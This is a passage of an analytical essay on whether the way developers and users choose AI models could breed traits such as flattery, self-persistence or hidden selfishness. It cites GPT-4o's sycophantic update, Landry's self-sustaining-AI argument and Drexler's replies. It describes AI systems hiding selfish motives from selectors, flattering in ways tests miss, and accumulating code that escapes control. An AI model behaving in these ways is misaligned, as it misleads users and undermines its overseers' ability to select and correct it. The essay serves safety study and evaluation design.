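GPT-4o gives each side some support. OpenAI controlled the model's reproduction and still selected for flattery, which its own rules discouraged. Charles Darwin called this kind of breeding "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. But OpenAI also noticed the flattery and reversed the update within days, which no wild environment would have done.

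People's control over how AIs reproduce is therefore most useful when they can see which traits they are selecting. Flattery was easy to see because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and anyone could post a screenshot, but a firm may not discover that its AI is hard to remove until it tries.

A capable AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so this can't explain how selection made it selfish. They see no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding. That seems right about deliberate deception, but faults can escape selection without anyone hiding them. Suppose a set of candidate models has 100 easily detected faults and 100 that are hard to detect, and testing removes 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Of the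 100 faults that remain, 90 are hard to detect. This doesn't make the models more selfish, but it makes the next round of testing less informative.

### Code that keeps itself running

Landry's argument would apply even if developers gave an AI harmless goals and tested it well. It goes roughly like this:

1. A self-sufficient AI would consist of many parts, which affect the world in more ways than any built-in control system could track.
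2. Some of these effects would help to maintain or copy the parts that caused them, so those parts would become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things, so an environment that suits them better and better would eventually kill us.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, which uses the theory's usual name, concludes that people can be safe from such an AI only by not building it.

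No present system is self-sufficient in this sense, because data centres depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, and companies decide which models to run. But the second step doesn't need an objective. A self-sufficient AI could start with no goals and still accumulate code that happens to keep its hardware working.

The weakest step is the inference that control will fail because it can't track every effect. A controller doesn't have to catch everything if it removes harmful variants faster than they spread. Suppose one part in 1,000 picks up self-spreading code in each maintenance cycle, and the controller reduces the number of affected parts by 10% per cycle, even allowing for their spread. The affected share then settles at about 1%. Our bodies control potential cancer cells in a similar way, usually for decades.

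A supporter of Landry could answer that the variants most likely to spread are those the controller fails to recognise, and that the theory is about the long term. If an irreversible failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years is 63%, but within a century it is only 1%. Someone deciding whether to build the system needs to know the annual chance, and an argument that control is impossible in principle doesn't provide it.

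### Is there anything that survives?

Drexler thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. Animals that don't preserve themselves leave no descendants, so evolution has organised every part of an animal around survival and reproduction. AI developers instead adjust parameters to reduce errors on training tasks, and keep the designs and methods that work well. They don't score a system on its own persistence.

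It is also often unclear what would persist. One AI service may use dozens of models, starting each when needed and stopping it a moment later. Many copies of a system can share what each has learned, so the knowledge continues after the individual copies are gone. Engineers can also put one team's idea into another team's system, whereas bats could not inherit the wings that birds evolved.

The aftermath of GPT-4o fits this picture quite well, since OpenAI carried over some of what people liked and dropped the model. But the argument overlooks that a trait can help a system last even when nobody is aiming for that. GPT-4o's style kept it in service for a while, though nobody had trained the model to stay in service. If developers often start from the systems that users refuse to give up, such traits will become more common.

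Drexler partly accepts this, acknowledging that language models can pick up survival-oriented behaviour from human writing and warning in a footnote about economic pressures on AI and on the companies that run it. But Drexler argues that these are risks of particular designs and conditions, which people can change, and not a basic drive that comes with intelligence. Drexler's main worry is a gradual evolution towards "pleasing humans", as with social media feeds that hold people's attention while weakening their judgement. The April update is a small example of this evolution.

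*The Resource Frame*, Drexler's revised version of the essay from January 2026, adds an argument about the burden of proof. People who think capable AI is bound to become a dangerous agent have to show this for every design, whereas Drexler has to show only that some designs remain under control. This is a good reply to the claim that safe designs are impossible, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who grants that some developers may build safe AI and expects less careful ones to outcompete them. To settle that question, we would have to know which designs people will copy.

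### Checking what does the selecting

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* says that current language models do nothing unless someone asks them something. Even if each model is passive in this way, or is a predictor with no goals, the next release may still differ from it in a predictable direction.

Anyone who wants to know where a series of AI systems is heading should therefore examine how people choose between versions, as well as what is inside each one. The intervention test works here too. Researchers could choose from the same set of candidates twice, once by users' immediate ratings and once by asking users a month later whether the advice had helped. If the two methods lead to versions with different habits, the choice of rating helps determine the direction of the series.

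It also helps to compare each new version with a fixed old one. In the example with five candidates, a tester who compared each version only with the previous one would see ten modest changes and might approve them all. Averages can also hide a trend. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

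These measurements become less reliable once developers use them to choose a model. A company that always releases the candidate with the lowest sycophancy score will partly select for candidates that flatter in ways the test misses. It can keep a second test out of the choice, but if it acts on a problem that test reveals, the second test becomes a criterion too, and the company will need a third.
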